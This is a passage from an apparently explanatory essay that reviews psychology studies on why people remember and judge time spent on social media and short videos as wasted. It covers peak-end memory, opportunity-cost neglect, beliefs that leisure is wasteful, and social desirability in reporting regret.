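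In another experiment, Leckfor and colleagues had 107 students spend seven minutes on each of five activities and report their mood after each. Positive feelings averaged 52 at the start, 44 after browsing social media and 58 after talking to a stranger. Negative feelings did not reliably change after social media. The Facebook users in Bath liked most of what they read, but these students felt less engaged, interested, happy and excited after browsing than at the start. Both results can hold, because a person may find each post mildly pleasant and still feel less positive after browsing.

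At the end, the students also ranked the activities by preference. They preferred watching television and texting to talking to a stranger, although the conversation had left them in at least as good a mood as television and a better one than texting. This compares mood with preference, not momentary feeling with memory, but it shows that even within an hour or so, people's overall judgments can differ from the feelings they have just reported. Effort, awkwardness or habit may also influence those judgments.

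Another possibility is that time online feels absorbing but leaves no memory of absorption. Psychologists call deep, effortless absorption in a task "flow", and expect it when goals are clear and difficulty matches skill. Knierim, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Flow on Social Media?*, asked 40 students in Germany to look back over the preceding hours, three times a day for five days, and list any activity that had produced flow. Software also logged their phone use. Only 14 of 673 reports, or 2%, concerned social media.

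Feeds and video apps accounted for 2% of the students' flow reports, not far below their share of the day. Students spent about 28 minutes a day using them on their phones, or roughly 3% of sixteen waking hours. They did report less flow when they used social media more than usual for them, but people may also pick up their phones because they are too tired to concentrate on anything else.

Knierim and colleagues collected no momentary ratings, so their study cannot show that memory understates what scrolling felt like. They acknowledge that short, scattered sessions may be hard to recall, but they think it more likely that scrolling seldom produces flow. A lack of flow also doesn't mean a lack of enjoyment, since watching a funny clip can be a pleasure even though it takes no skill and has no goal.

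### More fun and a worse use of time

Participants in the Bath experiments were never asked whether the time was wasted, and they had little reason to think it was, since they had set it aside and the first group received £5 for it. The 70 people in the later experiment chose words to describe their reactions to about 1,700 posts. They chose "interested" for 280 posts and "guilty" for seven. So reading posts seldom produces guilt by itself, at least when a researcher has asked people to read them. Any guilt about an evening on Facebook must come largely from the circumstances, or from what people think of such evenings.

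Researchers find guilt much more easily when people look back on sessions from their own lives. Wirz, Nguyen and Möri (2026), in *Binge-watching on TikTok vs Netflix*, surveyed 415 adults in the UK who watched several videos in a row on both social media and streaming services. They randomly assigned each person to recall the last time they had watched either several short videos or several episodes of a television show. The short-video sessions averaged 56 minutes and the television sessions 194. Even so, people who recalled short videos reported more guilt and less entertainment, and said they remembered much less of what they had seen.

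People found short videos less entertaining than episodes and also felt worse about watching them. But Wirz and colleagues collected only retrospective judgments, each person described only one format, and the situations differed in other ways. For example, most people had watched the short videos on a phone and the episodes on a television. The researchers therefore cannot tell whether short videos were less enjoyable at the time or only seemed so later.

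The result for memory is more surprising because the short-video group had generally watched more recently. In that group, 57% were describing something they had watched the same day, compared with 11% in the television group. Wirz and colleagues suggest that viewers who cannot remember what they watched may conclude that they wasted their time. If so, forgetting what they watched could lead people to call a session a waste even when they remember it as pleasant.

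The first Facebook experiment shows how this might happen. Less than ten minutes after browsing, people could recall only about nine of their 28 posts. The recalled posts averaged 3.86, compared with 2.30 for the forgotten ones and 2.79 for all 28, so someone who judged the session by the average of what she remembered would overrate it. But the nine recalled posts add up to only about 35, while all 28 add up to about 78. If she instead asked what she had to show for the time, she would count all 12 minutes but less than half of the pleasure. The experiment did not test whether people reason this way, but if they do, someone could remember a session as better than it felt and still judge it harshly.

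People can also remember how time online felt and still judge it differently afterwards. In the survey by Wirz and colleagues, people remembered longer sessions as more entertaining but also as conflicting more with their other goals, after the researchers controlled for format. The link with conflict was only just statistically significant, but it fits earlier research they cite, in which people who were enjoying themselves watched for longer and so ran into more conflicts with other obligations.

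Suppose that at midnight, when the student might have gone to bed, a clip comes up that is funnier than anything she has seen all week. It raises the peak of her evening, so she will probably remember the evening as more fun. It also keeps her watching for another hour, so she sleeps less. The next morning she has more reason both to say she enjoyed the evening and to call it a waste.

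## Do lost time and missed alternatives explain the judgment?

To judge that an evening online was wasted, a person needs some idea of how long she spent online and what else she could have done. She may misjudge the hours, overlook alternatives, or imagine better ones than she had.

### Does length count when the question is about time?

Asking whether time was wasted may itself draw attention to its length, and familiarity may do so too. *Duration sensitivity depends on stimulus familiarity* (2009) proposes that people ignore length when they judge an event in isolation, because they have nothing to compare it with, but should be able to take length into account when the event is familiar. Most people know what a normal session on their favourite app is like, so by this theory they should notice that three hours is a long one.

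People seem to regret longer phone sessions slightly more. In the sessions that Ahmed and colleagues recorded, duration had a correlation of 0.20 with regret, which is small and accounts for only about 4% of the variation in regret. In the mental arithmetic experiment by Hsu and colleagues, by contrast, duration had practically no correlation with remembered discomfort, but the two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

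People may still judge the pleasure by its average. *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation* (Mason, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people valued sequences of sums of money. A few relied only on the amounts they could recall. Most seemed to keep a running average or combine one with memory.

Length matters again when people judge a whole day. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research with the Day Reconstruction Method in three national samples, which found that the best predictor of how people judged a day was the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted. In that average, a three-hour evening counts nine times as much as a 20-minute chat. A student who asks herself "Was today a waste?" may therefore weigh the clips by the time they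 took, even if she neglects that time when she asks how much fun they were.

### How people judge how long they were online

*Losing Track of Time on TikTok?* (Jiang, Yan and Yang, 2025) summarises psychologists' different theories of how people judge time while it passes and how they judge it afterwards. During an activity, keeping track of time competes with the activity for attention, so time seems to pass quickly when something is absorbing and slowly when a person is waiting. Afterwards, people have to infer the length from memory, and the more events and changes they remember, the longer the episode seems.

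Under these theories, the same hour of clips can feel short while it lasts and long afterwards, because a feed is both absorbing and full of changes. But people forget most of what they scroll past, so the hour could also seem short in retrospect.

Jiang and colleagues tested 56 students at a Chinese university. Half watched short videos on their own accounts for 5 minutes 23 seconds, and the other half for 16 minutes 9 seconds. Each student also read popular science articles on a phone for the same length of time, and the order of the two tasks varied. The students estimated both durations after finishing both tasks, so that they would not be watching the time during the second.

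The students overestimated the shorter viewing session by about a fifth, judging it to be roughly six and a half minutes long. Their estimates of the longer session were about right on average, though individuals made large errors in both directions. They did no worse with videos than with articles, so the experiment gives no sign that short videos distort people's sense of time more than reading does, at least for the first 16 minutes.

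A study of everyday phone use didn't find that it made time seem to speed up either. Ross, Bayer and colleagues (2023), in *Tracking the temporal flows of mobile communication in daily life*, logged the phone apps 132 people used over two weeks and sent them six short surveys a day, which produced 9,081 reports. Participants rated how time had been passing "compared to the time on the clock" from 1 (much slower) to 5 (much faster), and the average was 3.17, slightly faster than the clock. When they had used social media in the previous ten minutes, their ratings were 0.06 points lower than at other times, so time had felt very slightly slower. They also felt they had a little more time on their hands. Messaging apps made no detectable difference.

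The obvious explanation is that people open social media when they have little to do and time is already dragging, a possibility Ross and colleagues raise. Their result therefore doesn't show that scrolling makes time feel slower, but it is evidence against the idea that people usually feel time racing when they scroll.

Some people nevertheless describe losing whole evenings. Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 16 of their participants. One had opened her phone to relax before sleep and found that "suddenly two hours has passed by". Such sessions were rare in the logs, where three quarters of sessions lasted 5.2 minutes or less and the longest lasted 149 minutes. The experiments on time estimation are too short to show what happens in the second hour of a session, and surveys sent at random moments will rarely arrive during that hour. People may also remember the few evenings when they lost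 track of time better than the hundreds of brief checks.

Errors grow when people estimate a whole week. The students in the TikTok experiment guessed how long they had spent on short videos over the past seven days, then looked up the real figure on their phones. On average, the guess was 1.5 times the logged time. This average somewhat exaggerates the bias, because an overestimate can raise the ratio far above 1, while an underestimate can lower it only as far as 0. If one student guesses double the true figure and another guesses half, their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. Even so, some people who regret the hours they spend on short videos each week probably overestimate those hours.

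### When the phone supplies the number

A screen-time display corrects such guesses, but it may also change what people think about. *Time Cost Consideration*, a draft article on consumer decisions, argues that people often overlook how much time a choice will take because time is intangible, passes without effort, renews every day and is rarely spent in a formal transaction. In a survey for the article, nearly 74% of people had not considered time at all in a recent decision, while fewer than 33% had not considered money. Stating how much time a choice will take should make people more likely to consider it.

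A screen-time display does show how much time a person has spent, but she usually sees it afterwards. While she watches, she is paying attention to the clips, not the time. When she opens the display on Sunday, she sees eleven hours and none of the clips. She could judge the time more harshly simply because the phone recorded the hours and not her enjoyment. Taking the figure into account is not a bias, because it is accurate and relevant to whether she wasted time, but judging by it alone would be. This extends the article's argument, which is based on purchases and services and includes no experiment with screen-time displays.

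The same effect may have influenced the interviews by Ahmed and colleagues. Each interview began with a dashboard of the participant's app usage, including how often and at what times of day they used the apps. People who have just looked at such a dashboard are more likely to talk about lost time, even if they weren't thinking about it before.

### Staying longer than intended

Regret seems to depend less on how long people stay online than on whether they stay longer than they meant to. The main evidence is Ahmed and colleagues' study of 1,445 sessions. In separate statistical models, the gap between intended and actual use predicted regret about twice as strongly as duration did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). In a model that included both, the coefficient for the gap hardly changed (0.72), but the one for duration fell to 0.18.

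This fits an earlier study by Lukoff and colleagues, which Ahmed and colleagues cite. Across 86,402 sessions of app use, a session's length did not predict how meaningful or problematic it felt. It mattered more whether the person had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit.

However, the comparison between the gap and duration is not quite fair, because the phone measured duration while participants reported the gap themselves, in the same survey as their regret. Someone who already regrets a session may conclude that she can't have meant to stay so long, which would strengthen the link between the reported gap and regret. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask people, as they open the app, how long they intend to stay.

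The drop in the coefficient for duration suggests that an hour someone planned to spend online causes less regret than an unplanned one. It doesn't show that duration is unimportant. The longer someone stays online, the more likely she is to overrun her intention, so a model that holds the gap between intended and actual time constant removes one of the main ways a long session could cause regret.

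Ahmed and colleagues also conclude that regret grows when a session takes time from sleep or work. The evidence for sleep is stronger. After adjusting for session length, they found that regret was 0.30 points higher on the seven-point scale for sessions between midnight and ten in the morning (95% interval 0.03 to 0.58). But they inferred lost sleep from the time of day, and some of those sessions must have taken place after people had got up. For work, they compared sessions that came straight after a productivity app, such as email or notes, with those that followed other apps. The difference was 0.18 points (interval −0.09 to 0.42), so there may be no effect.

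The interviews support the link with work more clearly. Participants said they most regretted sessions they had started in order to put off a task.

### What the free time would have to be worth

The value of the alternative can decide which of two sessions was the better choice, as sessions A and B show. Session A lasted 50 minutes and held 170 rating-minutes of enjoyment, while session B lasted 20 minutes and held 70. If the woman has 50 minutes to fill, choosing B leaves her 30 minutes for something else. Let v be the average rating of those 30 minutes. B is then the better choice on enjoyment alone when:

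70 + 30v > 170, so v > 100 / 30 ≈ 3.33

If she would have spent the half hour on a walk that she rates +5, B and the walk come to 220 rating-minutes, and session A was the worse choice. If she would have spent it waiting for a bus, at 0, session A was better by 100 rating-minutes, even though the sessions themselves are the same in both cases. Her memory of the sessions can't tell her which was the better choice, because the peak-end rule predicts that she will remember B more favorably whatever she would have done with the half hour.

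Judging by averages neglects duration, but this is a mistake only when the time left over would have been noticeably better or worse than the session itself. Suppose the free half hour would have been exactly as pleasant as session B, with an average of 3.5. B and the half hour then total 175, slightly more than A's 170, and comparing the averages (3.5 and 3.4) gives the same ranking.

A session can be worthwhile even if its last part was not. If her free time is worth 3 points, session A beats B by 170 to 160. But she would have done better to leave A after 45 minutes, before the nasty comment, with 180 rating-minutes from the videos and 15 more from the five minutes saved. She could correctly say that the session was worthwhile and that she stayed too long. This may be one reason regret follows the gap between intended and actual use more closely than it follows duration. If people plan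 to stop at about the point where something else becomes more valuable, only the minutes after that point are a loss.

The calculation counts only enjoyment during those 50 minutes. Half an hour of sleep has no rating while it lasts, and half an hour of essay writing may have a low one, but both can improve the next day. To count these later benefits, the woman would have to add them to v.

### Alternatives that people overlook

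People rarely make such a calculation while scrolling. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) argue in *Opportunity cost neglect* that buyers have to think of the alternatives to a purchase themselves and often don't. In one experiment, 75% of people said they would buy a DVD for $14.99, but only 55% said so when the option not to buy it included a reminder that they could keep the money for other purchases. The reminder contained nothing people didn't already know, so it should have made no difference if they were already weighing the alternatives.

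Later experiments found a smaller effect. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023), a meta-analysis with the same main title, combined 39 experiments in which 12,093 people made 14,005 choices. The average effect was d = 0.22, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If half of people would buy something without a reminder, an effect this size means about 40% would buy it with one. Without the original experiments, which had unusually large effects, d falls to 0.16.

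Only four of the twelve papers in the meta-analysis included choices about time. In these papers, reminders changed choices by 19.5 percentage points in a sample of 182, by 8.8 in a sample of 240, by 2.9 in a sample of 241 (which also included choices about money) and by 1.6 in a sample of 351. The effect was smaller in the larger samples, which often happens when small studies exaggerate an effect. Nearly all the choices in the meta-analysis were hypothetical.

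People may be more likely to overlook alternatives online than in a shop. A DVD has a price on it, but a feed doesn't show in advance how much of the evening it will take. *Time Cost Consideration* distinguishes between failing to notice how much time an activity takes and knowing this but not thinking of other ways to use the time. The student could make both mistakes. A clock on the screen would correct the first, but she would still have to think of the essay herself. She also chooses one more clip many times rather than three hours of watching at once, and each clip takes so little time that the essay may not come to mind.

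If the student overlooks her essay while watching clips at eleven at night, her regret at eight in the morning can correct the oversight. By then she is thinking about the unfinished essay instead of the clips, so she takes into account the writing time she was already losing the night before. Her later judgment is then better informed than any she could have reported while watching, even if she remembers her enjoyment perfectly.

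But some of the people Ahmed and colleagues interviewed knew at the time that they were staying too long, so their regret did not come from an oversight. One said, "I had that awareness, but I didn't do anything about it." Another kept scrolling despite a deadline. When people used social media to avoid a task, they often felt regret from the start of the session. For these people, the later judgment repeats one they had already made while scrolling, and a reminder of the alternative would have added nothing. A rating of enjoyment taken in the moment would not have captured this disapproval, because someone can enjoy a clip while disapproving of watching it.

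### Alternatives that people imagine

Hindsight can also make the alternatives look better than they were. Weiss and Kivetz (2019), in *Opportunity Cost Overestimation*, studied people who choose one of several attractive offers and then fail to use it. In five studies, people who had to choose because of an outside limit, such as time or money, imagined ways of using all the offers. They then felt they had missed every offer, although they could have had only one. This happened only among people who wanted to use all the offers at once.

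The same objection applies to the student's judgment of her evening. She called it a waste because it was worth 8, while sleep and a finished essay would have been worth 12 together. But the three hours between ten and one may not have been enough for both. If she had time for only one, she counted the same hours twice, and the clips were the better use of the evening if sleep and the essay were worth 6 each.

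She may also overrate her own discipline. Suppose that there was time for both, but that she would have managed it only with probability p, and would otherwise have watched television, worth 6. The evening without Instagram would then have been worth more, on average, if:

12p + 6(1 − p) > 8, so p > 1/3

If she usually finds some other distraction when she has an essay to write, she lost less to Instagram than she thinks. This matters for deciding whether to delete the app, because she would gain only what she would actually do instead. It matters less for judging whether she wasted the evening, because opportunity cost depends on the best alternative available, and she could have written the essay even if she was unlikely to. So her regret may be justified even though deleting Instagram would not have got the essay written.

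Either mistake is less likely late at night. At ten in the evening the student can imagine writing an essay, going for a run and calling her parents, but by one in the morning the only serious alternative is sleep, and she only has to put the phone down.

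## How far does the belief that screen time is wasteful shape the judgment?

The belief that screen time is wasteful could affect how a person judges an evening online in two ways. She could rely on the belief when her memory of the evening has faded, or the belief could make the evening less enjoyable in the first place. Experiments support the second effect, though it is modest. The evidence for the first comes mainly from research on how people report their emotions, which did not involve phones.

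### Answering from belief when memory fades

People seem to use different knowledge to answer "How do you feel?" and "How do you usually feel?". Robinson and Clore (2002), in *Belief and Feeling*, reviewed research on such reports and proposed a model of which knowledge people use under different conditions. Robinson and Barrett (2009), in *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion*, describe the model's two sources of knowledge. Episodic knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as how the student felt when the funniest clip came up. Semantic knowledge is general, such as her belief that Instagram is fun or a waste of time. When people can't remember the episode, they use the general belief.

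The model grew out of a puzzle about sex differences. Women reported more emotion than men when researchers asked about emotions in general, in the past or in imagined situations, but the difference was smaller when they asked about current feelings. This is probably because women believe they are more emotional than men, and this belief affects their answers more when they have no current feeling to report.

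Response times are another clue. Robinson and Clore asked people about their emotions over periods of different lengths. For periods up to the last few weeks, people took longer to answer about longer periods, as they would if they were recalling episodes and combining them. For periods longer than that, they answered somewhat faster as the period grew, and they took about as long to answer about "the last few years" as about "the last few months".

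Robinson and Barrett then looked in the answers for signs of belief, in three small studies with 69, 37 and 44 participants. In the first, students rated how much they felt each of 60 emotions "in general". Their faster answers agreed more closely with their self-esteem than their slower ones did. This pattern did not appear in the third study, where people rated how they felt "right now". These results fit the model. But people with high self-esteem may really feel better most of the time, so an answer that agrees with self-esteem isn't necessarily wrong.

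A simple formula, which is not part of the model, shows what the account implies for time online:

J = (1 − w)E + wB

A student's rating of her evening online can be modelled as J = (1 − w)E + wB, where E is how good the evening seems from what she can recall, B is how good she believes such evenings generally are, and w, between 0 and 1, is how much she relies on that belief. Suppose that on a scale from −5 (unpleasant) to +5 (pleasant), E is 3 and B is −1. If w is 0.2 the next morning, she rates the evening at 2.2. If w has risen to 0.8 two months later, she rates it at −0.2, although she has learned nothing new about the evening.

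By this account, w, the weight given to the belief, should be small when people answer questions in an app about the last few minutes and close to 1 when they answer a survey question about whether people spend too much time on their phones. Answers to general questions should therefore reflect people's shared belief about screen time more, and differ less from person to person than people's actual evenings did.

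General answers won't always be harsher than reports on single sessions, because people also hold favorable beliefs. German students gave WhatsApp more credit for closeness in a general survey than in reports on single sessions, and in the survey they may have been stating what they think the app is for.

Belief may affect a judgment of wasted time even more than a rating of how the evening felt, because the student has no memory of the evening she could have had instead. According to Robinson and Clore, people rely on general beliefs when they report hypothetical feelings. So even at one in the morning, with the clips fresh in her mind, she can estimate the value of an evening spent on her essay only from what she believes about writing essays.

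### Cat videos and wasteful leisure

The best experiments on this belief concern leisure in general. In *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment*, Tonietto, Malkoc and colleagues (2021) ran four studies with 1,310 people. They measured the belief by agreement with five statements, such as "Time spent on leisure activities is often wasted time". They expected it to reduce enjoyment more for activities that people pursue only for pleasure than for those that also serve another purpose.

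The first study surveyed 302 people on the Monday after Halloween in 2019 and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they had enjoyed what they did for Halloween. Some had gone to a party, a bar or a haunted house, while others had taken children trick-or-treating or handed out candy. In the first group, enjoyment was 3.6 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the belief that leisure is wasteful. In the second group, enjoyment had no reliable relationship with the belief.

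In the second study, 199 students rated how much they typically enjoyed various activities. Those who more strongly believed leisure was wasteful reported slightly less enjoyment of friends, television, hobbies and relaxation (a correlation of −0.16), but not of exercise and meditation (0.06). They also reported more depression (0.33) and anxiety (0.39).

Neither study can show whether people enjoyed themselves less or only remembered the experience less favorably. The Halloween ratings came four days after the event, and the students rated what they enjoyed "on average", a kind of question that Robinson and Clore expect people to answer from belief. Depression could also make people both enjoy their leisure less and think it pointless.

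The third study avoided most of these problems by changing the belief. Tonietto and colleagues gave each of 458 students one of four articles made to look as if they came from the *New York Times*. One described leisure as wasteful, another used the same text with "unproductive" in place of "wasteful", a third described leisure as productive, and the fourth was about coffee makers. The students then watched a compilation of funny cat videos, supposedly as a break, and rated how much they enjoyed it.

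| Article | Enjoyment (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Leisure is wasteful | 55.1 |
| Leisure is unproductive | 53.9 |
| Leisure is productive | 63.0 |
| Coffee makers | 63.8 |

The difference in enjoyment between the "wasteful" article group and the coffee-maker group just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), while the difference for the "unproductive" article was significant (p = 0.026). Together, the two negative articles lowered enjoyment by about 9 points compared with the other two, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. Praising leisure as productive did not raise enjoyment above that of the coffee-maker group. In a supplementary experiment with 189 students, an article calling leisure wasteful also made Tetris less enjoyable.

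Students who had just read that leisure is bad might have thought they were supposed to enjoy the video less. In the fourth study, 351 students therefore read either the coffee-maker article or one that described leisure as wasteful but presented this as good, with benefits such as lower stress. Those who read the leisure article still enjoyed the cat videos less (59.2 against 67.1). This makes disapproval a less likely explanation, but these students had still read that leisure is wasteful, and some may have adjusted their answers to match.

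The effect in both experiments was about a quarter of a standard deviation. It came from a single article and one short video, so the experiments don't show how much a belief held for years affects someone's judgment of a whole evening of clips. A long-held belief might have a stronger effect, or a good feed might make people forget it.

### Why the momentary rating is not neutral

If the belief that leisure is unproductive can make cat videos less enjoyable, it can lower momentary ratings as well as later judgments. Tonietto and colleagues asked for ratings just after the video, not during it, but they suggest ways the belief could affect the experience itself. For example, people who hold it may keep thinking about better uses of their time and so become less absorbed.

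Suppose the belief lowers the student's enjoyment by 8 points out of 100, which is 0.8 on her scale from −5 to +5. Over three hours, this reduces the value of her evening by 2.4, from 8 to 5.6. If she could otherwise have had a night's sleep worth 6, the belief changed the clips from the better choice to the worse one. She would then be right to call the evening wasted, partly because she already thought such evenings were.

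Her momentary ratings would correctly record a less enjoyable evening, but they wouldn't show how much she would have enjoyed it without the belief. Comparing them with her later judgment wouldn't show this either, because if the belief lowers both equally, the gap between them wouldn't change. A researcher who looked only at the gap would then conclude that the belief had no effect.

### Beliefs about control and beliefs about value

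Research on social media usually measures people's beliefs instead of changing them. Four surveys of 2,179 people in total examined what psychologists call social media mindsets, or core beliefs about the role of social media in one's life. The questionnaire developed for these surveys asks whether people feel in control of their use and whether they think its effects on them are good or bad. One statement used to measure the second belief is "Using social media is a waste of time for me."

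How much control people felt over their social media use was almost unrelated to whether they thought it was worthwhile. Someone can feel in full control of a habit she considers worthless. In one sample of 162 people, demographic differences and the amount, intensity and type of social media use together explained 2% of the variation in psychological distress. Adding the two beliefs raised this to 20%. Spending more time on social media was associated with more distress only among people who felt they had little control over their use.

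The earlier surveys linked well-being both to feeling in control of social media use and to believing that its effects are good. Parry and Coetzee (2025), in *Do mindsets really matter?*, found a link only for the sense of control. Among 1,858 young adults in South Africa, those who felt in control used social media less and reported better well-being. Those who thought its effects were good used it more, but their well-being was no better. The sense of control therefore has more consistent support, which fits the finding that people regret sessions that ran longer than they intended more than sessions that were merely long.

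Surveys taken at one time can't show whether any of these beliefs affects well-being. A belief that social media is out of control may distress people, but losing evenings to an app may cause both the belief and the distress. A depressed person may also take a bleak view of everything, including her phone. Even if the belief had no effect on people's well-being, it could still affect whether they call three hours of clips a waste.

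A much larger survey gives reason to doubt that most users think badly of social media. *Mindsets Matter* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2022), which had two Facebook employees among its four authors, surveyed 29,284 Facebook users in 15 countries. On a scale from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good), they rated Facebook 6.7 for themselves and 6.4 for society. But only about 2% of the people invited took part, and they spent more than twice as much time on Facebook as a random sample of users, so they probably liked it more than most users do. Teenagers, young adults and people in Western countries rated it lower, and most studies of regret over phone use draw on people like these.

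Ernala and colleagues used Facebook's own records to compare how long people said they spent on the site with how long they actually spent there. Time on Facebook had a more negative relationship with well-being among people who thought Facebook was bad. This difference was greater when time was measured by people's own estimates than by the records, though both effects were tiny. This is consistent with people's beliefs influencing their estimates as well as their experience.

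People who thought Facebook was bad did not overestimate their hours on it more than others did, and those who thought it was good overestimated slightly more. The last of the four mindset surveys found the same for social media in general among 93 students who submitted their phones' records. So if people overestimate the hours they spend online, a belief that the hours are wasted is probably not the reason.

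### Guilt after work and before sleep

Believing that leisure time is wasted may make it less restful, partly by causing guilt. For *The Guilty Couch Potato*, Hartmann, Reinecke and Eden surveyed 471 people about the previous day, including how they felt after work or school and what media they then used. Mainz University's *Using media as a stress reducer after a tough day at work* (2014) reports that the most exhausted people were more inclined to see their media use as procrastination and wasted time. They felt guilty about watching television or playing games instead of doing more important things, and they felt less recovered afterwards.

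The order may also be reversed. The British Psychological Society points out that people may feel guilty because television or a game failed to restore them, and so come to see the time as wasted. In that case, their judgment would reflect a real disappointment. A survey in which people report yesterday's tiredness, guilt and recovery all at once cannot show which came first.

More recent research shows that the effect of guilt can easily depend on the analysis. Grady, Ellithorpe and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Television Harms Relaxation, Games Help Us Detach?*, analysed reports from 407 students and other adults in the United States about media they had used within an hour of falling asleep. People who felt guiltier about their media use said they relaxed less, found it harder to stop thinking about their problems and felt less in control of their free time. Each additional point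 of guilt on a scale from 0 to 10 was associated with 0.45 points less relaxation on a scale of the same length.

These results come from statistical models that controlled for how exciting and challenging the content was. The researchers could rate this only when someone had named a title or genre, so answers such as "TikTok" did not qualify. Most of the 388 reports of social media use must therefore have dropped out, leaving mainly television and films. In a simpler model without these ratings, guilt had no significant relationship with how well people put their problems out of mind. The guilt was also mild, averaging 2.2 out of 10, while relaxation averaged about 9.

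Grady and colleagues suggest that some of this guilt comes from well-known advice against using screens before bed. A person who scrolls at midnight may therefore feel guilty even if she would have been awake anyway. But if scrolling is making her lose sleep, her guilt reflects a real harm.

In interviews, people often state the belief outright. Türkkan and Yücel (2026), in *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students*, interviewed 28 students in Türkiye who used their phones for at least four hours a day. One said, "I feel guilty because I know I'm wasting my time." Another felt guilty when she noticed her screen time going up, which suggests that seeing the number prompted her judgment. A third felt guilty because she knew she could be doing something more meaningful.

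Some of the students' accounts suggest that the time was not simply wasted. Several said that their phones helped them relax or cope with stress. One said she used hers mostly because she was bored and would not want to spend so much time on it if she had something else to do. If she really had nothing better to do, she gave up little by spending those hours on her phone. The interviews show how students explain their guilt, but not whether it came from a general belief that screen time is wasteful or from learning through experience that their phone use had downsides.

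### From television to smartphones

People worried about wasteful entertainment long before smartphones. They considered radio serials, comic books, cinema and arcade games harmful, particularly to the young. Critics of television called its viewers couch potatoes, a term Hartmann and colleagues still used in the title of a 2014 paper.

Much of the language has since changed from laziness to addiction. According to Ernala and colleagues, teenagers are familiar with accounts of smartphones as antisocial and addictive. One of the students in Türkiye said, "I think we're all addicted to our phones." She included herself, but because she was describing everybody, she seems to have been drawing on a general belief. Television may meanwhile have become more respectable, which would help explain why people in the British survey of binge-watching felt less guilty about episodes of a show than about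 short videos.

This history shows that a belief about a medium can spread widely before anyone has good evidence for it, but not that the belief is false for smartphones. The alarm about comic books proved exaggerated, but that is little evidence about phones, which are within reach at work, in bed and at dinner and so can displace more activities than a television in the living room could.

### The case that the belief is true

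People may believe that screen time is wasteful because they have wasted time on screens. Ernala and colleagues distinguish beliefs that come from a person's own experience online from those that come from outside sources, such as news reports. Someone who has repeatedly missed sleep because of Instagram has good reason to expect it to happen again. Her belief then summarises many evenings whose details she has forgotten.

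Relying on such a belief can make a judgment more accurate. Suppose the quality of the student's evenings varies around their average with variance V, and her memory of a particular evening has random errors with variance M. If her belief about the average is correct, the weight on the belief that makes her errors smallest is:

w = M / (M + V)

If her evenings typically vary by 2 points, V is 4. If her memory is typically off by 1 point the next morning, M is 1, and the best weight on her belief is 0.2. If it is off by 4 points two months later, M is 16, and the best weight is 0.8. These are the weights in the earlier example, where her rating fell from 2.2 to −0.2. So relying more on belief as memory fades need not be a bias, because a careful person would do the same.

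A mistaken belief biases her ratings more when she gives it more weight. If she believes her evenings are worth −1 on average but they are really worth 2, her belief is 3 points too low. At a weight of 0.2, this makes her ratings 0.6 points too low on average. At a weight of 0.8, it makes them 2.4 points too low, four times as much.

Tonietto and colleagues suspect that people learn the belief from cases where it is true and then apply it too widely. They gave 153 students a list of situations and asked them to tick those in which leisure feels wasteful. The most common answers were when they were procrastinating (68%) and when they should have been working (64%), which suggests that people are sensitive to what they give up for leisure. But 20% also ticked times when they knew that others, such as friends, were working. A friend's work does not by itself make a student's free time less valuable,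 so these students seem to feel that leisure is wasteful even in cases where they give up nothing important for it.

Evidence of harm could also justify the belief, but it is mixed. Ernala and colleagues found that an extra 54 minutes a day on Facebook was associated with well-being about 0.04 points lower on a five-point scale, but this may be because unhappy people use Facebook more. Some randomised experiments found that people felt better after cutting back on social media, while another that limited people to 30 minutes a day for two weeks found no benefit for their mental health. Even the positive results are uncertain because participants know they have cut back and, as Ernala and colleagues note, those who think social media is bad for them may report feeling better without it because they expect to.

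An hour of clips can do no damage and still be worth less than an hour of sleep, so the belief that screen time is wasteful doesn't depend on harm. A small average effect on well-being is therefore weak evidence that people are wrong to call their time online wasted.

### How an experiment could separate belief from cost

Researchers would have to vary the belief that screen time is wasteful separately from what people actually give up to find out how far each shapes the judgment. They could have everyone watch the same feed for half an hour. A randomly chosen half of the participants would give up half an hour of well-paid work to do so, while the others would have had to spend the time in a waiting room anyway. Both groups would know this before they started.

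After the session, half of each group would read an article that makes scrolling sound shameful but contains no facts about what it costs. The other half would read about coffee makers. Because the article comes after the session, it can't change how much people enjoyed the feed. Everyone would then rate how far the half hour was wasted, from 0 to 10. If the two influences simply add up, the average ratings would follow this pattern, where a is the rating with neither influence, b is the effect of the belief and c is the effect of the cost:

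| | Coffee-maker article | Article against scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Would have been waiting anyway | a | a + b |
| Gave up paid work | a + c | a + b + c |

If b is large and c is close to zero, people are repeating a belief regardless of what they lost by spending the time online. The reverse would mean that they are judging what they lost. Both effects are probably present, so the useful result would be their relative size. Some participants might guess what the researchers expected to hear, but presenting the article as part of an unrelated study would make this less likely.

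Another group could watch the feed on the same terms but wait two months before reading the article and giving their ratings. If people fall back on beliefs as their memories fade, b should be larger in this group. And c should be smaller, since some of them will have forgotten what they gave up.

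## Do people overstate regret because it sounds respectable?

Someone may call an evening online a waste because she believes it was, or because she thinks a responsible person would say so. A student who tells her tutor that she wasted the night on Instagram admits a lapse but also shows that she knows better. If she writes the same thing in a private diary, she probably means it, even if she is wrong about screen time.

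Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, define social desirability bias as the gap between a person's true attitude and the answer she gives when she expects others to judge it against a norm. The norm is what she believes people in her group think one should answer. In their account, she trades off the cost of departing from the norm against her dislike of misreporting. A simple formula, which is not in their review, describes the resulting compromise:

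a = t + k(n − t)

Here t is her true regret, n is the respectable answer, and k, between 0 and 1, is how far she shifts her answer from t towards n. If her true regret is 3 on a seven-point scale, the respectable answer is 5, and k is 0.25, she will answer 3.5.

Bursztyn and colleagues give three reasons people misreport: they fear practical consequences such as a fine, they worry about what others will think, and they want to keep a good opinion of themselves. Few adults risk a penalty for scrolling, so the other two matter more here. Anonymity can ease concern about other people's opinions, but it doesn't remove the wish to think well of oneself, so a student may still flatter herself in her diary.

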